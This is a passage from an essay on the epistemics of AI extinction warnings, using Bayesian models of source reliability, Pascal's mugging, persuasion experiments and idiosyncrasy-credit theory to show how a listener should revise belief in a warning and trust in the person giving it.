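
Converting back gives odds of about 1 to 38, or 2.6 per cent.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the expert's figure is the right one to use and a 70 per cent chance that hers is. Averaging the log-odds gives more influence to opinions close to zero. If she had started at one in a million, averaging the probabilities would still have taken her to 6 per cent, but averaging the log-odds only to about 1 in 24,000. The choice also matters when combining reference classes. Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures for extinction average 3.75 per cent by the first method and 0.03 per cent by the second.

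In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that simple averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. A few high values can pull up a simple average even if most plausible values are low. But a decision may depend on those high values. If there is an even chance that the risk is 20 per cent and an even chance that it is almost zero, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 10 per cent.

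Even at 2.6 per cent, the expert has more than doubled the listener's estimate. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, which carried a crew of seven at the time of the *Challenger* disaster. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which is about 1 in 10 million flights. The risk of a single flight is not really comparable to the risk from a century of AI development, but 2.6 per cent and the 1 per cent she started with are both so far above either figure that this hardly matters. She had reason to take the danger seriously before the expert spoke, and his warning mainly affects how much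 effort she should think it deserves.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a doubtful probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can name a number so large that the expected deaths still outweigh five dollars. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he would sooner have questioned his understanding of rationality than pay.

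Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presented the problem as a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal. The mugger offers to repay double the contents of Pascal's wallet, then ten times. Pascal refuses both offers but admits a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his promise. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal sensibly replies that this is much less likely, since he doubts that the mugger has so much money. The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and would keep any promise, however large, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His mistake is to fix the probability before hearing the promise, because the mugger can then choose a reward large enough to outweigh it. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, an expected gain of 99 days, and Pascal hands it over.

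Someone could use the same trick with AI. A speaker does not make catastrophe more likely by pointing out that it would also prevent trillions of future people from being born. The listener should first judge how likely it is, then consider the stakes when she decides what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if we count everyone who might ever live, preventing extinction becomes the top priority however small the risk.

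The objection mostly fails, however, when the probability is a few per cent. A probability of 2.6 per cent is about 260 trillion times larger than Pascal's, and it matters even counting only the eight billion people now alive. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes the same point about risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, which are ordinary in medicine and insurance.

But a high risk of catastrophe does not mean any particular action would reduce it. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss in favour of heaven in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but the chance that paying him would help is tiny, so this is still a mugging. Someone deciding whether to give up a career to work on AI safety should therefore ask how much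 difference she could make.

Small effects add up, so the tiny effect of a single action is a poor reason for a whole society to do nothing. By a rough calculation in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, crossing a road once without looking adds about 8 in a million to the risk of injury. Someone who did it every day for sixty years would have about a 16 per cent chance of being hurt.

The objection also has some force when nothing supports the estimate of a few per cent. People often say 1 or 5 per cent when they mean only that they can't rule something out. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that this default is unsafe, because in large systems probabilities often approach 0 or 1. The chance that twenty tossed coins all land heads, for example, is about one in a million. Bostrom's mugger exploits the same habit when he reminds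 Pascal that everyone is fallible. In the pooling example, 6 of the 6.7 percentage points come from the expert, so that result is only as good as the listener's reasons for giving him 30 per cent weight.

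## How a surprising claim changes trust in the speaker

When Fricker's usually reliable informant said she had seen flying saucers, her hearer wondered whether she had gone crazy. The hearer treated the claim as evidence about the speaker. Häggström's friends may have done the same with his warning when they turned their attention to his state of mind. The calculations so far have left this out because they used a fixed false-report rate for each speaker, as though listeners already knew how reliable the speaker was. Listeners usually don't know this, and they judge it partly by what the speaker says.

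### A model in which belief and trust move together

In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model of a listener who revises both opinions at once. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with its main rival. It needs three numbers:

- h, the listener's prior for the claim
- r, the speaker's reliability, meaning the probability she gives to his being reliable on this matter
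- a, the probability that an unreliable speaker would make this claim

A reliable speaker makes the claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable speaker makes it with probability a, whether or not it is true. Before the speaker says anything, the listener treats the truth of the claim and the speaker's reliability as independent.

She can then hear the claim for two reasons. The speaker may be reliable and the claim true, which has probability hr. Or he may be unreliable and make the claim anyway, which has probability a(1 − r), and in a fraction h of those cases he is right by luck. Adding the two gives the total probability of the report, hr + a(1 − r). Bayes' rule then gives

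new probability of the claim = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

new reliability = hr / (hr + a(1 − r)).

Suppose the listener thinks the claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true and is 90 per cent sure that the speaker is reliable. Suppose also that an unreliable speaker makes the claim half the time, whether or not it is true, so that a = 0.5. Imagine 10,000 speakers in this position. The claim is true for 90 of the 9,000 reliable speakers, and only those 90 make it. Of the 1,000 unreliable speakers, 500 make the claim, and 5 of these are right. So 590 speakers make the claim, of whom 95 are right and 90 are reliable. Hearing the claim therefore raises the listener's confidence in it from 1 to 16 per cent and lowers her trust in the speaker from 90 to 15 per cent.

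Now suppose that an unreliable speaker would make this claim only one time in a hundred. Then only 10 of the 1,000 unreliable speakers make it, alongside the same 90 reliable ones. The listener should be about 90 per cent sure that the claim is true and 90 per cent sure that the speaker is reliable. The two cases differ only in how often an unreliable speaker would make the claim. The table gives the results for other values of a, always starting from 1 per cent belief in the claim and 90 per cent trust in the speaker.

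| Chance that an unreliable speaker would say this | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust in the speaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 15% |
| 10% | 48% | 47% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% |

Trust falls whenever h, the prior probability of the claim, is below a, the probability that an unreliable speaker would make it. The new reliability divided by the old one is h / (hr + a(1 − r)), which is less than 1 when h < hr + a(1 − r). Subtracting hr from both sides leaves h(1 − r) < a(1 − r), so h < a, provided the listener had some doubt about the speaker to begin with. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as a prior of 0.5, which is correct when a is 0.5. A newspaper loses no trust by reporting a winning lottery number, because an unreliable newspaper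 would be no more likely to print that number than the number was to win.

In the last row of the table, trust rises even though the claim was improbable. This happens when unreliable people would hardly ever make the claim. A car salesman who would say anything to make a sale is very unlikely to volunteer that the gearbox is failing, so if a salesman does say it, we should become more confident both that he is honest and that the gearbox is failing.

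The result therefore depends heavily on what an unreliable person would say, which is hard to judge for AI. We have no reason to expect people with poor judgment about AI to divide equally between alarm and reassurance, so the coin toss is only a convenient default. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as random when they may be systematically biased. If unreliable experts are mostly drawn to frightening stories, a is close to 1 and a warning should greatly reduce trust in the speaker. If they mostly exaggerate the benefits of their own products, a is low and the same warning should reduce trust only slightly. A listener who doubts the speaker because "he would say that" is making an assumption about a that may be wrong.

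In the earlier worked example, a report from a speaker with a false-report rate of 1 per cent raised the probability of a claim from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 per cent. That example left out the effect on trust in the speaker. In the new model the false-report rate is a(1 − r), so a rate of 1 per cent could describe a speaker who is 90 per cent likely to be reliable and who, if unreliable, would make the claim one time in ten. His word still raises the probability of the claim to about 8 per cent, but the listener's trust in him on this matter falls from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent.

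### Doubting the claim without distrusting the speaker

Bovens and Hartmann assume that a reliable speaker is never wrong, so anyone who doubts the claim must also doubt the speaker. This keeps belief in the claim close to trust in the speaker. The assumption is too strict for forecasts about AI, since a careful and knowledgeable person can be wrong about a machine that nobody has built.

Suppose a good expert would make the claim 98 per cent of the time if it were true and 2 per cent of the time if it were false, while a poor expert would make it 3 per cent of the time in either case. If a listener starts out 1 per cent sure of the claim and 90 per cent sure that the expert is good, hearing the claim leaves her about 30 per cent sure that it is true and still about 90 per cent sure that the expert is good.

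More generally, a claim lowers trust in the speaker when an unreliable speaker would be more likely than a reliable one to make it. Here the good expert would make the claim 2.96 per cent of the time, counting both true and false cases, and the poor expert 3 per cent of the time, so hearing it should barely change the listener's view of which kind of expert is speaking. Hearing the claim should make her more confident that it is true, but not enough to make it probable. So a person can think highly of an expert's judgment about AI, hear the expert's warning, and reasonably still think it is probably mistaken.

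This reasoning works only if good experts make this mistake often enough. If they made the claim falsely one time in a thousand, and everything else stayed the same, her belief in it would rise to about 70 per cent. A listener who says "he's brilliant, but he's wrong about this" is assuming that brilliant people are wrong about this sort of thing fairly often, and she ought to have some reason for thinking so.

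### Explanations that a surprising report revives

A speaker may be unreliable because he is mistaken, joking, lying or repeating what his friends think. Listeners usually don't consider these possibilities, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes showed why they start to when a report surprises them. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a chapter of his textbook on probability theory, he remarked that small children will believe anything they are told, while adults learn to allow for the reliability of the source when they hear something hard to believe.

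His example concerns eleven machines that make widgets. Ten of them make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector takes a box without knowing which machine filled it and tests fifty widgets, all of which are defective. If the box must have come from one of these machines, Bayes' rule makes it almost certain that it came from the eleventh. But this conclusion defies common sense, because even the eleventh machine would practically never produce fifty defective widgets in a row.

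Jaynes then added a third possibility, with a prior of one in a million, that the machine had malfunctioned and 99 per cent of its widgets were defective. This makes no visible difference for the first few widgets. The probability that the box came from the eleventh machine climbs to about 91 per cent after seven bad widgets. Then it falls, and after the eleventh bad widget the million-to-one explanation, which Jaynes called a dead hypothesis resurrected by the evidence, is more likely than not.

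Trust in a friend can change in the same way. Suppose you think there is a 2 per cent chance that your friend has fallen in with people who talk constantly about the end of the world, and that if he has, he will certainly repeat what they say. You would ignore that possibility when he gives you advice about your laptop. But suppose he tells you something you had given a 1 per cent chance of being true, and that he would otherwise say only if it were true. His claim alone raises the probability that he is repeating his new friends from 2 to 67 per cent, and the probability that the claim is true from 1 to 34 per cent.

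People who give warnings may feel insulted when a listener looks for explanations of this kind, but the arithmetic requires it. Her mistake would be to consider only explanations that discredit the speaker. In Jaynes's example, the revived explanation concerned the machine, and the inspector's tests were accurate. A surprising warning may likewise show that the listener has overlooked something about the world. If she had always assumed that people could switch off a dangerous AI, she should ask how sure she was of that as well as of her friend.

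She can also work backwards from her present belief to the one she held before the warning. According to *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), another chapter of Jaynes's book, the statistician I. J. Good had shown how to use probability theory in this way to measure how strongly we believe something, such as the existence of extrasensory perception. Suppose a listener thinks an expert is 19 times more likely to give a warning if it is true than if it is false, and after hearing it she puts the danger at 5 per cent. Her odds are now 1 to 19, so before the warning they must have been 1 to 361, a prior of about 0.3 per cent. If that prior seems too low to her, either her 5 per cent is also too low or she trusts the expert less than she supposed.

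### Speakers who count as evidence for the opposite

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a speaker can be useless but no worse. The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allow for speakers who are wrong more often than they are right. They describe a speaker by his chance, from 0 to 1, of telling the truth on a yes-or-no question. A speaker at 0.5 is no more accurate than a coin toss, and one at 0 is always wrong, so the listener should believe the opposite of what he says. Collins and colleagues call this anti-reliability and give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a customer might take as a sign that it is worse.

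The listener doesn't know the speaker's true figure, so she spreads her probability over all the possible ones. Let M be the average of this spread. After he makes the claim, its new probability is

Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)).

Hearing the speaker make a claim raises the listener's belief in it if M is above 0.5 and lowers it if M is below 0.5. For example, if she thinks a claim is 40 per cent likely to be true and the speaker's M is 0.3, hearing him say it should lower her estimate to 22 per cent.

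She then revises the spread by giving more weight to the figures that made his statement more likely. It follows that M changes by

V(2h − 1) / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)),

where V is the variance of the spread, a measure of how unsure she is about him. M falls whenever h is below 0.5, and it falls further when V is large.

Suppose two listeners both give a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, and both put the speaker's average chance of being right, M, at 0.9. The first has known him for years and is fairly sure that his true figure is close to 0.9, so the variance of her estimate, V, is only about 0.008. The second has just met him and thinks he is probably right about nearly everything but may be wrong about nearly everything, so her V is 0.045. When he makes the claim, both listeners raise its probability to about 8 per cent, but the first listener's M falls only to 0.83, while the second's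 falls to 0.49. Because 0.49 is just below one half, the second listener should treat the next thing he tells her as very slight evidence of the opposite.

In this model, a strange claim damages a well-established reputation much less than a good first impression, but the established reputation makes the claim no more believable than the first impression does. This matches the behavior of people who listen patiently to an old friend's fears about AI, remain unconvinced, and still ask him to fix their computer.

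Anti-reliability may also help explain why groups drift apart. Collins and colleagues report that simulated communities whose members follow Olsson and Angere's rules typically split into camps with increasingly extreme opposing views. Each camp loses trust in the other because of what the other says, and eventually treats the other's statements as evidence for the opposite. The same could happen between people who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings, if each group hears the other's opinion as a sign of bad faith.

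### Whether it is wise to judge people by what they say

We usually prefer to judge a speaker by results. If a friend has diagnosed ten laptops correctly, you can trust him with the eleventh even if his diagnosis surprises you. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with judging a speaker by how well his statements fit what we already believe, and both models describe this second method. Listeners often have to use it when no results are available, and they can't wait to see whether AI destroys humanity before deciding whom to trust about it.

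Merdes and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. Each simulated listener received ten reports from one source on whether a hypothesis was true. The listeners began undecided and mildly trusting, estimating the source's reliability at about two-thirds on average. Some revised their trust after every report, using one of the two models, and some kept it fixed. The researchers repeated this thousands of times with sources ranging from perfect truth-tellers to perfect liars.

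Listeners who kept adjusting their trust in a source ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of listeners who never adjusted it. Listeners who began by trusting a consistent liar never found out it was lying, because its lies didn't contradict one another and the listeners had nothing else to check them against.

The researchers then told the listeners how often hypotheses of this kind were true. Olsson and Angere's listeners judged the sources' reliability considerably more accurately, but the accuracy of their beliefs improved much less. When such hypotheses were nearly always true or nearly always false, listeners who revised their trust relied so heavily on this knowledge that they almost ignored the reports. In these cases, Olsson and Angere's listeners did worse with very reliable sources than listeners whose trust never changed.

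That last result should concern anyone who is almost certain that AI is safe. If she trusts each person less for telling her otherwise, even excellent witnesses will hardly affect her opinion. The same applies to someone who is almost certain of catastrophe and trusts people less for offering reassurance. However, the simulated listeners heard only bare statements, while a person listening to a friend can ask for his reasons and check some of them.

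If the listener remembers why she lost trust in the speaker, she can correct her opinion of him when his claim turns out to be true. In the first worked example, she ended with 16 per cent belief in the claim and 15 per cent trust in the speaker. If she later learns that the claim is true, her trust should rise to about 95 per cent, higher than it was at the start, because she had doubted him only for saying something improbable. She would not make this correction if she remembered only that he was unreliable. Merdes and colleagues point out that listeners who store their new belief and their new trust separately lose the connection between them, and their final opinion can then depend on the order in which they heard the reports.

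Other speakers can also restore the listener's trust. If a second, independent speaker whom she trusts as much as the first makes the same claim, her belief in it rises from 16 to 78 per cent and her trust in the first speaker recovers from 15 to 74 per cent. A third such speaker would bring her trust in the first to 93 per cent. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* reports the same pattern in an experiment. One report of an unlikely hypothesis lowered people's estimate of the source's reliability, and further reports supporting the hypothesis raised the estimate again. So the first person to give a strange warning may lose more trust than those who repeat it later, even if all of them are equally good judges.

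### Experiments with unexpected claims

Collins and colleagues tested in a series of experiments whether people revise their trust in this way. Participants read claims about ordinary topics such as cough remedies, ovens and horse races. Some saw an expected claim, such as that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink. Others saw an unexpected one, such as that one of the best remedies is Valium. The speaker was either someone they would tend to trust, such as Michael the clinical nurse specialist, or someone they would not, such as Michael the drug addict.

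The 99 people in Experiment 1a rated how convincing each claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. Trusted speakers raised the rating by 1.84 points on average, and distrusted speakers lowered it by 0.72. Experiment 2a repeated this with 79 people recruited online, and the changes were larger, with a rise of 2.23 points for trusted speakers and a fall of 1.73 for distrusted ones.

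The falls in ratings look like anti-reliability, and the researchers conclude that their results fit Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. But people were asked how convincing the claim was, and they may have understood this question differently the second time. Someone could find a drug addict's recommendation of valium as a cough remedy unconvincing without taking it as evidence that valium works less well.

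Experiments 1b and 2b reversed the procedure. People rated the speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, learned what he had said, and rated him again.

| | Experiment 1b (131 people) | Experiment 2b (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Change after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |
| 95% interval for the unexpected claim | −1.43 to −0.80 | −0.64 to +0.22 |

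Expected claims improved the speaker's rating in both experiments. Unexpected claims clearly lowered it in the first, but the second was inconclusive because its interval ranges from a moderate fall to a slight rise. This may be because the claims surprised the second group less. The online participants in Experiment 2a had given the unexpected claims an average of 4.31 out of 10 before hearing who made them, compared with 2.96 in Experiment 1a. Experiment 2b also had fewer people. The average rating changes combine trusted and distrusted speakers, so they don't show how much recommending valium lowered the nurse's rating.

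In Experiment 3, the researchers tested trust more subtly, without asking the 416 online participants about the speaker. Some participants imagined overhearing Michael make an expected or unexpected claim about coughs, and then say that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Everyone rated only the second claim they heard, which the researchers had chosen because people would have no strong opinion about it. Those who had first heard something unexpected rated the second claim 0.64 points lower than those who had first heard something expected (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 1.05).

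A comparison group heard no first claim. Its ratings were only 0.09 points below those of the group that heard an expected claim, but 0.56 points above those of the group that heard an unexpected one. This suggests that unexpected claims lower ratings more than expected claims raise them, although neither difference from the comparison group was large enough to be conclusive by the researchers' standard.

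The experiment still provides good evidence that people use one claim to judge the speaker's next one without being prompted. The claims were unexpected, but nobody had shown them to be false. So a person who warns a friend about AI may find the friend slightly less inclined to believe him about something else, long before anyone knows whether the warning was right. But the effects were small, and Michael was a stranger whom participants knew only from a short description. If Olsson and Angere are right about the effect of a settled opinion, a friend of twenty years should lose even less credibility.

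### Learning about scientists from their agreement

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) studied how people judge real experts on climate change, a subject on which many already had firm opinions. It asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 per cent of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. At each level, people gave their own belief from 0 to 100. They also rated the skill and bias of the scientists who agreed and of those who dissented. Skill meant the ability to detect the truth, and bias meant a tendency to take a position whatever the evidence.

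The distinction between skill and bias matters because either can produce agreement. Scientists in a field will tend to converge on the truth if nearly all of them are skilled, but they will also agree if nearly all of them are biased in the same direction. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, a completely biased scientist is an unreliable speaker with *a* = 1.

In a control group of 847 people who received no other information, belief in human-caused climate change rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists. Each extra point of agreement also raised people's ratings of the agreeing scientists' skill by 0.15 points and of their bias by 0.11, so people were changing their opinions of the scientists as well as of climate change. Republicans and Democrats started from very different opinions of the scientists but changed them in broadly similar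 ways.

Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in how people saw the scientists, mostly in how skilled they seemed, accounted for 45 per cent of the effect of agreement on belief. In two further samples the figure was 40 per cent and 9 per cent, so the share is quite uncertain. These estimates also assume that people's opinions of the scientists affected their beliefs about the climate. Some people may instead have come to agree with the scientists and judged them skilled as a result.

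The averages hide a lot of variation. About a quarter of the control group believed in human-caused climate change less at 99 per cent agreement than at 50 per cent. When agreement went from 97 to 99 per cent, 54 per cent of people lowered their belief. Two extra points of agreement add very little evidence, and many people who answer nearly the same question twice will give a slightly lower answer the second time for no particular reason, though some may have thought that such complete agreement looked like collusion. The fall between 50 and 99 per cent is harder to explain as random variation. Changes in people's view of the agreeing scientists' skill predicted these declines, while party, other demographic details and general trust in university scientists did not.

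The remaining 1,698 people read one of two short passages before answering. One described the long history and foundations of climate science, and the other described how scientific institutions limit bias. Neither discussed how likely it was that humans were changing the climate. The history passage raised belief by 2.36 points out of 100, on top of the effect of agreement, and raised ratings of the agreeing scientists' skill by about 2 points. The institutions passage raised skill ratings by a similar amount, but its effect on belief was uncertain. Neither passage much changed how biased people thought the scientists were. The researchers assigned the passages at random, so this is better evidence than the earlier estimates that people will believe a claim more if they learn why its supporters might be competent to make it. However, the effect was small, and climate science has a long record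 to describe.

### How far a message can be from what people think

Psychologists have also studied how a message's discrepancy, its distance from what listeners already believe, affects how much they change their minds. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reviews the early experiments, which seemed to conflict. In 1957 Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found that people moved most towards positions moderately different from their own and hardly moved towards very different ones. But in 1960 Zimbardo led college students to think that a close friend disagreed with them, and the students changed their opinions most when the disagreement was greatest.

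Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, proposed that both results could be right. They started from the theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people find it uncomfortable to disagree with someone they respect and try to relieve the discomfort. A person reading a message alone can't argue with its author, so she must either change her mind or think less of the author. Thinking less of the author is easy if he is only moderately credible and has said something extreme, but difficult if he is highly credible. As the researchers expected, a moderately credible source changed opinions most with a moderately discrepant message. For a highly credible source, opinion change increased from small to moderate discrepancies and did not significantly decrease when the discrepancy was large.

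Bochner and Insko suspected that these messages had not been extreme enough. In 1966 they had sources recommend between eight and zero hours of sleep a night, and predicted that even a highly credible source would lose influence if its advice became extreme enough. But for the highly credible source, opinion change rose overall in a nearly straight line as the recommended hours fell. Nemecek points out that opinion change dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation, but the drop was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of a limit, and it counts against the simple idea that people stop listening to anyone who says something extreme.

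Bovens and Hartmann's model can accommodate this result. Suppose an unreliable speaker has a 50 per cent chance of making a claim whether or not it is true. If a listener is 90 per cent sure that a speaker is reliable, hearing him make a claim with a prior probability of 1 per cent lowers that confidence to 15 per cent. If the listener starts out 99.9 per cent sure, the same claim lowers it only to 95 per cent, and a claim a hundred times less probable lowers it to 17 per cent. A more credible speaker can therefore make much less probable claims before listeners stop trusting him, but he can still lose their trust. Neither the model nor an experiment about sleep can show whether the extreme AI risk claim is far enough from most people's beliefs to make them distrust even a highly respected expert.

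A message can surprise a listener because it is far from what she believes, which is called discrepancy, or because it is far from what she expected the speaker to say. A recommendation not to sleep at all is usually surprising in both ways. Nemecek tested 183 students at a small college, using sources whose views they could predict, to see whether the apparent effect of discrepancy really came from the speaker defying expectations. Discrepancy had its own effect even when the speaker was equally surprising.

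When a statement is very unlike the speaker, listeners have another way to avoid believing it without thinking less of him. Nemecek describes research suggesting that they then question whether he really said it, or decide that someone has taken it out of context or that he meant something milder. If a sensible engineer says over dinner that AI may kill everyone, his friends may take him to mean that it will cause a lot of trouble. They can then agree with him without considering what he actually said.

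The psychologist Ilan Yaniv found that when people make an estimate and then receive someone else's, they give the advice less weight the further it is from their own figure. This seems to conflict with Bochner and Insko's result, but advice that people give less weight can still move them further. In the earlier averaging example, an expert's figure of 20 per cent moved a listener from 1 to 6.7 per cent. If he had said 90 per cent and she had cut his weight from 30 to 10 per cent, she would have moved to 9.9 per cent. If she had cut his weight to 5 per cent, she would have moved only to 5.5 per cent, less than when he said 20.

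## Credibility as a limited stock

People who fear that AI may kill everyone sometimes talk about a milder danger instead, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, to keep their listeners' trust. They treat credibility as a limited stock that can support only so much improbability or so many unusual claims. The limit could come from how strongly a speaker's word counts as evidence, how much oddness other people will tolerate, or the speaker's record of past warnings. Advice that suits one of these limits can be wrong for another.

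### What a speaker's word can support

It is convenient to measure evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithms of likelihood ratios, because they can be added instead of multiplied. One bit doubles the odds. The speaker in the earlier worked example had a likelihood ratio of 90, so his word supplied log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. Raising a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 to even odds takes log₂ 999, or about 10 bits. The listener was therefore about 3.5 bits short of even odds, which is why she ended at 8 per cent.

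The speaker doesn't use up his bits by speaking, as he would use up a budget. If his false-report rate stays the same, his next claim still carries 6.5 bits, however strange the last one was. The number can also change with the subject. A witness who is right nine times in ten supplies 13 bits when he names the winning ticket out of 1,000, but only about 3 when he says that the ball from the urn was white.

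So the evidence limits how improbable each claim can be and still be believed, but not how many claims a person can make. The number is also limited when the listener is unsure about the speaker, because each strange claim can then change her opinion of him.

### Henry and the celebrities

The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume, imagined a man called Henry who tells stories about meeting famous people. Henry says he bumped into Woody Allen in a bookshop, got stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford, and met Osama bin Laden at a disco in Beirut. Any one of these stories is remarkable but believable. As the list grows, his friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin concluded that extreme improbability makes us doubt a witness, whatever makes the story improbable, so we should be no more willing to believe a report of a miracle.

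In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, the philosopher Lydia McGrew replies that Henry loses credibility because his stories are independent of one another. Suppose each meeting has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that Henry is an extravagant liar, which here includes practical jokers and the like. He has an 80 per cent chance of telling a given story if it is true or if he is a liar, and no chance otherwise.

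| Stories Henry has told | Chance that the first is true | Chance that he is a liar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 2% | 99% |
| Three | just over 1% | 99.99% |

If Henry is honest, three unlikely meetings with celebrities must all have happened, and one meeting doesn't make another more likely. His being a liar would explain all three stories with a single unlikely fact. Each meeting has a probability of 1 in 100, or 6.6 bits of improbability, so three come to about 20 bits. The probability that he is a liar is also 1 in 100, or 6.6 bits. The difference of 13.3 bits means the odds are 10,000 to 1 that he is lying. By the third story, his friends believe roughly what they believed about the celebrities before he spoke.

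McGrew argues that a report of a single event, however improbable, can't have this structure. That is right about the probability of the claims, but less clearly right about trust in the person making them. On the same figures, one story with a prior of one in a million would also leave Henry 99.99 per cent likely to be a liar, if a liar would tell it just as readily. The story would become a hundred times more probable, though still only 1 in 10,000, whereas three separate stories gain almost nothing. Several improbable claims therefore reduce trust more than any one of them would alone, but a single claim can reduce it as much if it is improbable enough and unreliable people readily make it.

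### Short timelines, superintelligence and extinction

People who warn about AI often make several startling claims in one conversation. They may say that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that this will happen within ten years, and that it may well kill everyone. A listener can come to doubt them, as with Henry when he gets to his third celebrity.

But the claims are not independent. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of both is 1 per cent. The claim that anyone will build superintelligence at all does not lower that chance, because it follows from the claim that someone will build it within ten years. If she treated all three as independent, each with a 10 per cent chance, she would get 0.1 per cent instead. Using McGrew's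 other figures, a 1 per cent chance for the whole story leaves a 50 per cent chance that the speaker is unreliable, no worse than after one of Henry's stories. With the mistaken 0.1 per cent, she would put the chance that the speaker is unreliable at 91 per cent.

Adding a date makes a prediction less likely to be true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will ever be built, and a 10% chance that it will be built within ten years. A speaker who insists on ten years is asking her to accept a claim she considers five times less likely. A speaker who mainly wants to argue that superintelligence would be dangerous could leave the date out, though he would then lose his best reason for calling the matter urgent.

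A speaker is closer to Henry's position if he also urges his friends to have their bodies frozen after death, give away half their income and support open borders. None of these follows from the danger of AI, so a listener who finds them all implausible may explain all his views, including his warning about AI, by his attraction to strange ideas. She should still ask whether this makes him unreliable. Someone who readily takes up unusual ideas will hold more wrong ideas than most people, but is also more likely to notice a real danger that others overlook.

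### Idiosyncrasy credits and weirdness points

Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that a person builds up credit with a group by making a good impression on its members. This credit determines how far he can depart from the group's expectations before it punishes him. He earns it by conforming early on and by being good at what the group does. Being likeable, or having status elsewhere, also helps. He loses credit through poor performance and odd behaviour, and when none is left the group stops regarding him as a member.

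Hollander meant the theory to explain why leaders seem both to conform to a group's rules and to change them. They earn credit by conforming and use it later to make changes. A person has separate credit in each group he belongs to, so an opinion that loses an engineer no credit with colleagues may lose him a good deal with his in-laws. Hollander also suggested that someone with high status loses less for the same odd behaviour than someone on the margins. Expectations depend on the role, so a leader expected to innovate can lose status by avoiding risks. By the same reasoning, a person hired to find dangers might lose it by keeping quiet about one.

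Hollander's 1958 paper was purely theoretical, and he admitted that a single balance of credit, known to its owner, only approximates reality. Two years later he published an experiment in which small groups worked through a series of problems. One member, secretly working with the experimenter, was usually right but sometimes broke the group's rules. The others accepted more influence from him when he followed the rules at first than when he broke them from the start. This supports the idea that early conformity helps, but the other members could soon see that he was good at the task, and nobody can show a friend a similar record of correct answers about whether superintelligence kills people.

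Credibility also makes people more willing to tolerate an expert's warnings, even if they don't believe them. Friends may let a respected colleague talk about extinction every week and keep inviting him back without ever raising their estimate of the risk.

Peter Hurford applied a similar idea to persuasion in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014), an essay for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Hurford argued that if one thing about you seems weird, the rest of you will seem weird too. Hurford therefore advised effective altruists to push one unusual cause, dress conventionally, and choose more ordinary policies that are almost as good, and even suggested that the movement might leave AI risk to a specialist institute and say less about it elsewhere.

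Hurford began by saying the evidence was not very strong, and ended by asking for a proper review of the research and some market testing. The claim that pushing one cause would work better than pushing four was only a hypothesis. It gets some support from the experiment by Collins and colleagues, in which one unexpected claim made people slightly less convinced by the speaker's next claim.

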